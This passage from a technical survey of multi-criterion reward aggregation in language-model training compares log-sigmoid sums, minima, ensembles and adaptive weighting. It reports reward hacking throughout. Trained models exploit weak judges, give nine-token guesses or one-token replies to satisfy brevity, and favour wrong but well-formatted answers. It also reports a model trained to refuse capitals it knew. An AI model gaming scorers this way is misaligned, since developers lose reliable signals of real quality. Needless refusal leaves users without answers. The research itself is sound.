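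The missing lower limit may not be the main reason the log-sigmoid did worse than PAR, because reward hacking happens at high scores, where the two curves flatten almost equally fast. Three points above the reference, the slope is 0.047 for the log-sigmoid and 0.045 for the sigmoid. However, the two methods used different references. Suppose the starting model's scores on a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The log-sigmoid's reference, the 85th percentile, is then about 2.1 points above the mean. For a response 4 points above the mean, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.13, while a sigmoid centered on the mean has a slope of 0.02. The log-sigmoid therefore keeps rewarding further increases at scores where PAR has nearly stopped doing so.

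Two other results in the study fit this explanation. Reward hacking appeared late in training with a sigmoid whose midpoint was three points higher, although that curve was also three times as steep. The reward model's predictions also became unreliable once it predicted that a response would beat the reference more than about 80% of the time. If the standard deviation is above 1.3, a response at the 85th percentile is predicted to beat an average response more often than that. Testing a log-sigmoid with a lower reference, or a sigmoid centered at the 85th percentile, would show whether the curve or the reference mattered more.

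GRPO has no critic, so Fu and colleagues used it to test their explanation. They compared PAR with the raw reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data but did not retest the log-sigmoid. With PPO, the raw reward led to collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR stayed stable. With GRPO, the differences were smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw reward's win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, and PAR ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% to 81%.

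This pattern is consistent with the critic explanation, but the decline on Llama shows that reward hacking can also happen without a critic. GRPO also undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening because it divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, four responses with centered scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 have sigmoid rewards between 0.993 and 1.000, but their advantages range from −1.64 to 0.91. PAR would therefore have less effect under GRPO even if critic stability played no role.

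### Why the two studies differ

In both studies, the log-sigmoid did better than the raw reward. Their results differ on how much protection it gives, possibly because of several differences between the experiments.

The strength of the KL penalty is one of them. Raising a response's centered score from 3 to 5 adds only 0.042 to the log-sigmoid reward. By the exponential formula, this multiplies the response's odds by about 8 at γ = 0.020, the weakest penalty that Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness, and by about 4,300 at the later study's penalty of 0.005. A nearly flat reward can therefore still change a model a lot if the penalty is weak enough. The actual effect is smaller when training stops before reaching the optimum, but the later study clearly left more room for reward hacking. Shorter training in the earlier study is an unlikely explanation, since its 20,000 steps with batches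 of 32 responses are far more than one pass through 33,000 prompts.

The two studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared models at matched KL divergences, which shows how much improvement each reward gives for the same amount of change. Fu and colleagues used one penalty and one stopping point for every method, which is closer to how a developer would use these methods without tuning each one separately. Their judge was also independent of the preference data, so it may have noticed failures that T5-XXL would have missed. The datasets, reward models and language models differed too, and no experiment changes these factors one at a time.

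The later study weakens the claim that the log-sigmoid reliably prevents reward hacking. It uses a single reward, so the model has nothing to trade off and the study doesn't test conjunction. A log-sigmoid sum could still select better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness at moderate divergence, even if stronger optimization exploited both scores.

### Later tests with several scores

Two studies from 2026 apply the log-sigmoid sum to several scores, but neither repeats the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum to combine three existing reward models, without training a language model on the result, and measures how often the combined score agrees with people's choices between two responses.

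On votes from LM-Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the log-sigmoid sum agreed with people 56.6% of the time, against 56.5% for a plain average of the standardized scores. On a second dataset, the log-sigmoid sum scored 59.5% and the average 58.9%. The best of the three reward models did better alone, with 60.4% on the first dataset and 60.2% on the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the log-sigmoid sum behaved much like an average.

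This is a weak test of the AND because the three models all scored general quality, so there was little reason to require a good score from each. Each model also used the median of its training scores as the reference for every prompt. The result does suggest that the transform makes little difference to an ordinary choice between two responses. But picking the best of 191 responses, or training a model for thousands of steps, favors extreme scores, where the log-sigmoid and the average differ more.

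Li and colleagues included the log-sigmoid sum in their GRPO experiments with two pass/fail criteria. As noted earlier, transforming pass/fail scores only changes the criteria's weights. They transformed both criteria in the same way, so GRPO computes exactly the same advantages as for a plain sum.

One criterion was always a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The other was either a response of fewer than 200 tokens or a negative final answer, a criterion that imitates a faulty grader. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training.

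| Model and second criterion | Correctness only | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short response | 31.0% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, short response | 50.3% | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 50.3% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, negative answer | 76.6% | 6.1% | 7.0% |

The log-sigmoid sum failed as badly as the plain sum, and the small differences between them are noise. These runs had no KL penalty, but a penalty of 0.01 did not keep the plain sum from failing on the Qwen models, and a penalty of 1 almost stopped them from learning.

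The experiment doesn't contradict the earlier results, which used continuous scores. A strict AND was not enough either. Li and colleagues rewarded the minimum of correctness and brevity, so only responses that were both correct and short received a reward. Accuracy was 12.5% on the smaller Qwen model and 20.5% on the larger one, because both models had learned to guess in about nine tokens. Their answers were always short enough and sometimes correct.

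## Why a conjunction of imperfect scores can be exploited

A conjunctive rule rewards outputs that score well on every criterion. Those outputs are good on every criterion only if the scores are right, and training tends to find outputs for which they are wrong. The rule can be exploited in four ways. The score for the weakest criterion may contain errors, and conjunctive rules give the most reward for raising that score. The scores may be too high for outputs near or below the reference, where the reward still rises steeply. Several scorers may have the same error. Finally, an output can score well on every criterion and still fail on something that no score measures.

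### What a pass means after training

Suppose a safety scorer passes 95% of safe outputs and 5% of unsafe ones. If a share s of the model's outputs is safe, Bayes' rule gives

p(safe | pass) = 0.95s / (0.95s + 0.05(1 − s)).

| Share of outputs that are safe | Chance that a passing output is safe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% |

A developer who checks the scorer on a model whose outputs are 90% safe will find that about one in 170 outputs that pass is unsafe. If optimization then changes the model so that only 5% of its outputs are safe, half of the outputs that pass will be unsafe, even though the scorer has not changed.

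Rewarding this scorer's passes cannot cause such a drop by itself, because safe outputs pass 19 times as often as unsafe ones. The drop has to come from rewarding another criterion. For example, when users ask for dangerous instructions, most of the answers that a helpfulness scorer passes may be unsafe. If only 5% of those answers are safe, and the two scorers' errors are unrelated, half of the answers that pass both scorers are still unsafe.

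The example also keeps the scorer's error rates fixed, but training can raise them by favoring the kinds of unsafe output the scorer misses. If 5% of outputs are safe and the share of unsafe outputs that pass rises from 5% to 50%, only 9% of the outputs that pass are safe.

### The lagging criterion

Suppose a response has a centered score of 3 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. Under the log-sigmoid sum, one more point of harmlessness adds 0.62 to the reward, and one more point of helpfulness adds 0.03. These gains are the same whether the higher score reflects a real improvement or a scoring error. Exploiting a flaw in the harmlessness scorer to gain one point therefore adds about 20 times as much reward as doing the same with the helpfulness scorer. Under the raw sum, both exploits add the same amount. Under the minimum, only the harmlessness exploit increases the reward.

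This focus on the lowest score is useful if that score is accurate, but it makes the reward depend heavily on the scorer for that criterion. If the score is low because the criterion is hard to satisfy honestly, fooling the scorer may be the easiest way to raise the reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often an AI judge is wrong when it newly marks a rubric criterion as met during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with the judge marking each criterion as met or unmet. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of newly met criteria that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between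 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

These runs show that new passes on criteria that had been failing can be wrong more often than right. A conjunctive rule rewards those passes most, but the reward in these runs was a weighted average, so they don't show how much worse a conjunctive rule would be. In about a third of the mistaken passes, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. The judge had failed to apply the AND inside a single criterion, and no aggregation rule can correct that afterwards.

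### What concave rules protect against

The best argument for concave rules is that they limit the effect of overestimated scores far above the reference. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably rank responses in that range. Once a score is 3 points above the reference, further increases can add no more than 0.05 in total to the log-sigmoid reward. Raw scores have no such limit, so a single enormous overestimate can outweigh all the other scores.

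Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how serious this can be even with a KL penalty. They treat the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value increases. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, other models can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. They construct such models by slightly raising the probability of the rare outputs with rewards above some threshold.

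For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³.

| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

In the second row, the model behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so its true quality barely changes unless true utility is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

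An upper bound on the reward prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing 0.001% of outputs can add at most 0.00001 to the average. More generally, the gain cannot exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.012 in the second row. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, but its upper bound is 0, so the average reward cannot rise above 0. If the base model's average reward is finite, the gain also shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

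Concavity alone does not guarantee this protection. The square root is concave, but the rewards in the example still have a heavy tail after it is applied. The logarithm in the IRT also has no upper bound, but it gives the same rewards an exponential tail, which is light enough. The transform must also be applied to every criterion, or one extreme untransformed score could still dominate the total.

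The bound must also apply to each output's reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the model's average reward makes matters worse. A few extreme outputs can bring the average close to its ceiling while barely increasing the KL divergence, and improving anything else then adds little to the bounded average.

The argument does not establish whether heavy tails cause the reward hacking seen in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from one of the models. If a language model produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.

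Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty improves true utility without limit, but only if the errors are independent of utility. In practice, the errors probably depend on utility. For example, a scorer might be accurate on very good and very bad outputs but make large random errors on middling ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, yet its highest scores would go to middling outputs. They suggest that some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

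The rubric experiments confirm that a bounded reward can still be hacked. Mahmoud and colleagues used a reward that always lay between 0 and 1, but with the weaker judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A bound on the reward can also misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose rewards are limited to a fixed range, so it would have no incentive to account for huge losses.

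### Errors near and below the reference

Concave rules reduce the reward for overestimates only where they flatten. The table shows how much a 2-point overestimate adds to the reward at different correct centered scores.

| Correct score | Score with error | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | IRT, β = 2, η = 1, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 1.74 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

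When a score is well below the reference, the log-sigmoid preserves almost all of any error in it, and the IRT doubles the error. A steeper penalty for low scores increases the reward for improving a bad answer, but it equally increases the reward for only making the answer look better. If adding a disclaimer raises a dangerous answer's raw score by 2 points, the IRT raises its reward by much more.

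Fu and colleagues found low scores relatively safe to optimize and high scores more prone to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues similarly advise setting the reference where the reward model makes meaningful predictions. If errors grow with the score, a concave transform suppresses the worst of them, but raising the reference extends the steep part of the curve into the range where the scores are less reliable.

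With pass/fail verdicts, a mistaken pass earns exactly as much as a correct one, whatever the shape of the transform.

### Errors that several scorers share

A developer who doesn't trust one scorer can use several for the same criterion and require a pass from all of them. Suppose two safety scorers both have the error rates in the Bayes example, and 5% of outputs are safe. If their errors are independent, an output that passes both is safe 95% of the time. If they always make the same errors, such an output is safe 50% of the time, as with one scorer.

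For continuous scores, the equivalent of a conjunction is to take the lowest score from several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human judgment. With best-of-k sampling, they saw no overoptimization under the minimum, even with 12,500 samples and a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. Averaging the five scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced quality. They point out that the minimum works as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the output.

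That condition often fails with real preference data. *Helping or Herding?*, published two months later, used human judgments. Its ensembles also reduced reward hacking, especially when their members had been pretrained separately, but the minimum did worse overall than the mean or median. Several kinds of reward hacking remained. Lists made up about 8% of the preferred answers in the helpfulness data, but about half of the answers from a model trained on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy.

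These results come from averaging the ensemble's rewards. Taking the minimum instead might have prevented some of them, because only three of the five reward models, used alone, pushed the share of lists to about half. But all five led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so the minimum would probably not have helped there.

The algebra shows why. Write the score from model j as q + c + uⱼ, where q is true quality, c is an error that all the models share and uⱼ is model j's own error. Then

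min(q + c + u₁, …, q + c + uₙ) = q + c + min(u₁, …, uₙ).

The shared error remains in full. The same is true of the mean and the median.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyze the mean in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If c and uⱼ both have a variance of 0.5, the error of the average has a variance of 0.6 with five scorers and cannot fall below 0.5 however many scorers are added. They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal c. If every scorer rates one output a point higher than another, it may be a point better or they may all overrate it, and only outside evidence, such as a reliable test of the answer, can show which. For best-of-k, they derive an upper limit on how much the chosen output's score overstates its quality. This limit grows with the square root of log k, so going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises it by 58%.

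*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for KL-regularized training. As a developer averages more reward models, true performance approaches that of a model trained on their shared average, which includes any error they share. The effect of an error also grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

Researchers still use the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that learns directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the minimum as a form of pessimism, along with the mean minus a penalty for variance. Both rules lower the reward when the scorers disagree. When two rubric judges strongly disagree about a response, *Judging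 the Judges* (2026) removes it from the GRPO update by replacing its reward with the group's average, but a response that both judges overrate stays in the update.

### How similar are AI judges' errors?

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges' average verdict has the same variance as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for panels of language models.

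| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were the most accurate, at 91% to 93%, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. All nine judges in the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared far fewer errors with weaker open-weight models than with each other. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, though a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still slightly more accurate.

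Judges also share errors when they mark individual rubric criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language model judges with two classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted verdict. When one classifier, Jev, confidently disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. Some of this overlap may come from noisy labels or from conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric left out.

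Unlike these studies, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models on the verdicts, and found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a shared error can spread well beyond the training examples. They rewarded two models for correct answers to factual questions and gave half credit for "I don't know". Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, when asked new questions about former states, Llama refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known, although it still gave nearly all of them when the researchers blocked "I don't know".

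In another run, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected, so the verdicts caused the refusals. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the answers, and the two models then refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Requiring all five judges to approve, at the same thresholds, would have rejected at least as many. A conjunction protects against a mistaken pass by one scorer, but it also rejects a good answer whenever any one scorer fails it.

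Scorers for different criteria can also share errors, especially if one judge marks them all. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus noise plus a bias toward features such as length or flattery. Suppose a response has centered scores of −1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a more confident tone adds 2 points to each without improving the response. Its estimated probability of being good on both rises from 0.07 to 0.53. A conjunction reduces the gain from inflating one score, but here the change in tone inflates both.

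### Properties that no score measures

Even a perfect scorer measures only its own criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their stronger judge, then had the three reference judges compare its medical answers with the original model's. The reference judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they did not.

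On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this pattern, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 9% to checks for errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead someone. The researchers did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the declines.

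A conjunctive rule might have helped with the errors that the rubrics mentioned. The model met about half of the criteria covering those errors both before and after training, and under a conjunction extra content could not have made up for failing the rest. Changing the aggregation rule would have made no direct difference to faults that the rubrics left out. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits criteria, which makes it harder to satisfy a rubric with a fixed template but cannot add a missing requirement. A developer has to judge whole responses without the rubric to find one, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

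## Criteria neglected during training

Training can make a model worse on one criterion even when every score is accurate. If the other criteria are easier to satisfy, the model can get more reward by improving on those while declining on the harder one. Concave and multiplicative rules change which criteria are at risk without removing the risk.

### The covariance law

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang derive a condition for when this happens. For one prompt, let p(y) be the current model's probability of giving response y, and let u(y) be the aggregated reward. Suppose a training step maximizes the average of u minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current model, where η is the step size. By the exponential formula, the new probability of y is p(y) · exp(ηu(y)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When η is small,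 this is approximately

p(y) · [1 + η(u(y) − ū)],

where ū is the current average of u. The average score on criterion i therefore changes by approximately

η · Σ p(y) · rᵢ(y) · (u(y) − ū) = η · Cov(rᵢ, u).

To first order, a criterion improves only if its score covaries positively with the aggregated reward, meaning that responses with higher rewards tend to score higher on that criterion. With many prompts, whether the criterion improves depends on the average of the covariances for each prompt.

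For a weighted sum, the covariance is

Cov(rᵢ, u) = wᵢ · Var(rᵢ) + Σ wⱼ · Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ), summing over the other criteria j.

The first term is never negative, so the score on a criterion falls only if responses that do well on it do badly enough on the others. Both terms depend on what the model currently writes, so the score can rise early in training and fall later under the same weights.

With pass/fail scores, the covariance between a criterion's score and the reward cannot be negative if every response that passes the criterion gets at least as high a reward as every response that fails it. A product meets this condition for every criterion, because any failure sets the reward to zero. An equally weighted sum of two criteria also meets it, because a response that passes a given criterion scores at least 1 and one that fails it scores at most 1. With three criteria, the sum no longer meets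 the condition, because a correct answer that fails on format and length scores 1, while a wrong answer that passes both scores 2. If a model gives only these two kinds of answer, training on the sum makes it less accurate. The product is zero for both, so it provides no training signal.

Products of scores and sums of their logarithms lose this guarantee when the scores are graded. Suppose a model gives a long answer half the time and a short one otherwise, and the developer scores each answer for correctness and brevity. The table shows how correctness covaries with the reward in two such cases.

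| Scores for (correctness, brevity) | Covariance with the sum | Covariance with the sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Long (0.8, 0.4), short (0.25, 1.0) | −0.007 | 0.034 |
| Long (0.9, 0.2), short (0.4, 0.6) | 0.013 | −0.036 |

In the first case, the logarithm heavily penalizes the short answer's low correctness, so correctness improves, whereas the sum would have reduced it. In the second case, the lowest score is the long answer's brevity, so the logarithm favors the short answer, and one step with η = 1 reduces average correctness from 0.65 to 0.61. A sum of logarithms protects whichever criterion has the lowest scores, which may not be the most important one.

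### A comparison of nine algorithms

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing algorithms for training on several objectives. Their main experiment used mathematics problems with three pass/fail criteria. Accuracy required a correct final answer. Clarity required a boxed answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as numbered items or words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the average training response so far. Simple rules checked all three, so there was no learned scorer whose errors a model could exploit. But the conciseness limit gets stricter during training, because the average falls as the model learns.

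The researchers counted a criterion as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the usual noise, while another criterion improved. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy suffered interference under every algorithm except PAMA, which failed to learn the task. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only the linear rule caused interference. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B.

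In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three runs, accuracy ended at 54% when it was the only criterion and at 36% with all three equally weighted, and the average response shrank from 505 tokens to 113. Accuracy fell 14 points from its peak with all three criteria and 6 points when trained alone, so training on several criteria explains most of the 14-point drop but not all of it.

Smooth Tchebycheff gives more weight to criteria whose current averages are far below the best values seen so far. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, training with it led the model to give one-token responses. These scored 1.00 for conciseness, 0.24 for following instructions and 0 for helpfulness. The researchers measured helpfulness by word count, up to 150 words. Such a collapse is hard to reverse because of the covariance law. If every response has one token, none is more helpful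 than the others, so the covariance is close to zero whatever weight helpfulness has.

Nash-MTL applies Nash's product to the training step. It computes a gradient for each criterion, then looks for the combined step that maximizes the product of the criteria's predicted gains, with taking no step as the disagreement point. Each gradient's weight is one divided by that criterion's predicted gain, so a criterion that would otherwise gain little has more influence. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B still fell from its peak. On IFEval, helpfulness averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.31 between runs, so the method's effect on helpfulness was unpredictable.

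All nine algorithms use weighted sums of rewards or gradients, and most change the weights during training. None multiplies the scores of a single response or adds their logarithms. The comparison is therefore evidence that reweighting often fails to protect a criterion, but it did not test log-sigmoid sums or geometric means.

The ranking of the algorithms is also uncertain, because the main comparison has only one run for each. Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises a criterion's weight whenever that criterion's covariance with the training signal falls below a target. In the main comparison, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 4 points from its peak with COVER and 14 points with the linear rule. Over three runs at the listed default target, it fell 16.5 points with COVER and 14.9 with the linear rule. A much higher target reduced COVER's loss to 10.1 points, but accuracy had 74% of the total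 weight by the end of training.

### Declines that the law misses

The covariance law accounts for only some of these declines. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of training prompts, and it ended slightly below its starting level while instruction following improved by 0.19. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 50% to 36%, although almost no prompts had a negative covariance for it. On a summarization task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and a measure of how much of the reference summary they covered fell from 0.24 to 0.05, although only 2% of prompts had a negative covariance for coverage.

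Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes a single small step. It also assumes that the step can adjust each response's probability separately. A real update changes weights that all prompts share, so a model that learns to be brief where brevity does no harm may also become brief where it needs to reason at length. This also matters for products and gates, because the guarantee for pass/fail scores relies on the same assumption.

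It is unclear why Qwen3 fared better. Lu and Jiang's analysis of convergence suggests that training is less likely to stall when a model already gives the best response fairly often. But they could not test the analysis directly because it depends on quantities that take too much compute to calculate for modern models.

### Profile aliasing and shortcut lock-in

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in two stages. The first is profile aliasing, where different sets of scores have the same total. For example, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format may both score 1. The second is shortcut lock-in, where the model learns the easy criteria first, and responses that satisfy only those become so common that few correct answers remain for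 training to reinforce.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. By step 40, the most common responses were wrong answers that met both the format and length criteria.

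Aliasing alone does not explain this result, since any rule that produces a single number gives some different profiles the same reward. Three pass/fail criteria have eight possible profiles, which a sum sorts into four levels and a product into only two, because seven of the eight have a product of zero. The more specific problem with the sum is that it ranks a wrong answer with good format and length above a correct answer that fails on both.

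### Adaptive weighting

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), updates the weights after every training step. Each criterion's weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

- Shortfall, log(1 + exp(5(μ̄ − μᵢ))), which is large when the criterion's recent average μᵢ is below the mean of all the averages, μ̄.
- Volatility, 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ, which is large when the scores vary widely relative to their average.
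- Progress, log(1 + exp(−5Δᵢ)), which is large when the latest change in the average, Δᵢ, is negative.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.25 while format and length average 0.85 each. If the weights use only the shortfall factor and are scaled to add up to 3, accuracy has a weight of 2.32, and format and length have 0.34 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length then scores 2.32, and a wrong answer that passes both scores 0.68. The method multiplies signals about the criteria rather than the scores themselves, so a high score on one criterion can still compensate for a low score on another within a response.

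The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores on three mathematics benchmarks. The rule in the third row, from earlier work, gives more weight to the criteria that have recently improved most.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 25.6 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
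| More weight on recent improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 51.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 60.7 |

Only AMRP left the model more accurate than before training. A developer who cares mainly about correct answers would choose that model over the one trained with equal weights, but the arithmetic and geometric means both rank the equal-weights model higher. The minimum ranks the AMRP model higher, as do power means with an exponent below about −0.4, including the harmonic mean. A geometric mean can therefore penalize low accuracy too little to reflect a strong preference for accuracy, unless accuracy also has a larger weight.

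These figures are averages for each criterion, so they don't show how often a single response did well on all three. If all three were pass rates, the Fréchet bounds would put that share between 26% and 38% for the model trained with equal weights, and between 0% and 61% for the AMRP model. The true share for AMRP may be near the top of its range. Yuan and colleagues explain that on hard problems the model often reached the length limit before closing the required tags. Many of those unfinished responses probably also lacked a correct answer, so the two failures would overlap.

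They also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised accuracy to 45.9%. With these weights, a correct answer that fails the other two criteria scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that passes both. Weights of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for each of the others would have scored these answers 2 and 1. They did not test such a weighting, so a better set of fixed weights might match AMRP. The fixed weights they used also satisfy the condition for a non-negative covariance, yet accuracy ended 10 points below the untrained model's, another decline on test problems that the first-order law would not predict.

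The optimizer also made a large difference. With equal weights, accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO and 54.3% under PPO. AMRP raised the PPO result only to 57.8%. AMRP's benefit also depended on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions with citations, AMRP raised average correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. When Qwen3-4B trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the overall score rose only from 78.9 to 79.5. Those three scores were strongly correlated, so improving one usually improved the others.

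### How one low log score affects a GRPO group

Sums of logarithms can also neglect a criterion under GRPO when one response has a near-zero score. That score can account for most of the spread in the group's rewards, so normalization shrinks the differences among the other responses. The effect grows with the size of the failure. For example, if seven responses have rewards of −0.2, −0.4 and so on down to −1.4, the normalized differences among them shrink as an eighth response's reward falls further below −1.4.

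| Lowest reward | Advantage of the best response | Advantage of the seventh | Advantage of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 1.53 | −1.09 | −1.53 |
| −8 | 0.62 | 0.12 | −2.61 |
| −13.8 | 0.52 | 0.24 | −2.64 |

A log-sigmoid reward of −8 could come from a single harmlessness score about 8 points below its reference. A reward of −13.8 is the logarithm of one millionth, the floor in the earlier example. In both cases, training switches from discouraging the seventh response to encouraging it, although that response's reward has not changed. The gap between its advantage and the best response's shrinks from 2.62 to 0.50 in the first case and to 0.28 in the second.

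If the first seven responses are equally harmless and differ only in helpfulness, helpfulness is the neglected criterion. A worse failure by the eighth response barely increases its penalty, because an advantage in a group of G responses cannot be below −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 for a group of eight.

Ordinary sums can have the same problem, as with ToolRLA's large penalty for violations. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, notes that high-variance components can dominate both the total reward and the advantage. Logarithms make this more likely because they have no lower limit.

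### Normalizing each criterion separately

One way to limit this effect is to normalize each criterion's scores before combining them, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The method standardizes the scores within the group, as Montero and colleagues do before taking a soft minimum. It then adds the results and normalizes the totals across the training batch. Applied to log-sigmoid scores, this would stop an extreme harmlessness score from hiding differences in helpfulness.

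GDPO also preserves some distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses, and one fails both of two pass/fail criteria. GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it passes one criterion or both, while GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for passing both, before the batch normalization.

But normalizing each criterion separately makes the rule compensatory again. Within each group, GDPO amounts to a weighted sum, with each criterion weighted by the inverse of its standard deviation. Adding standardized log-sigmoids would no longer give the logarithm of a joint probability, and a criterion on which the responses barely differ would count as much as one on which they differ greatly.

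Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to use software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of responses had the correct format with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would remove the shrinkage in the table above. That version had an accuracy of 29.3%, but none of its responses had the correct format.

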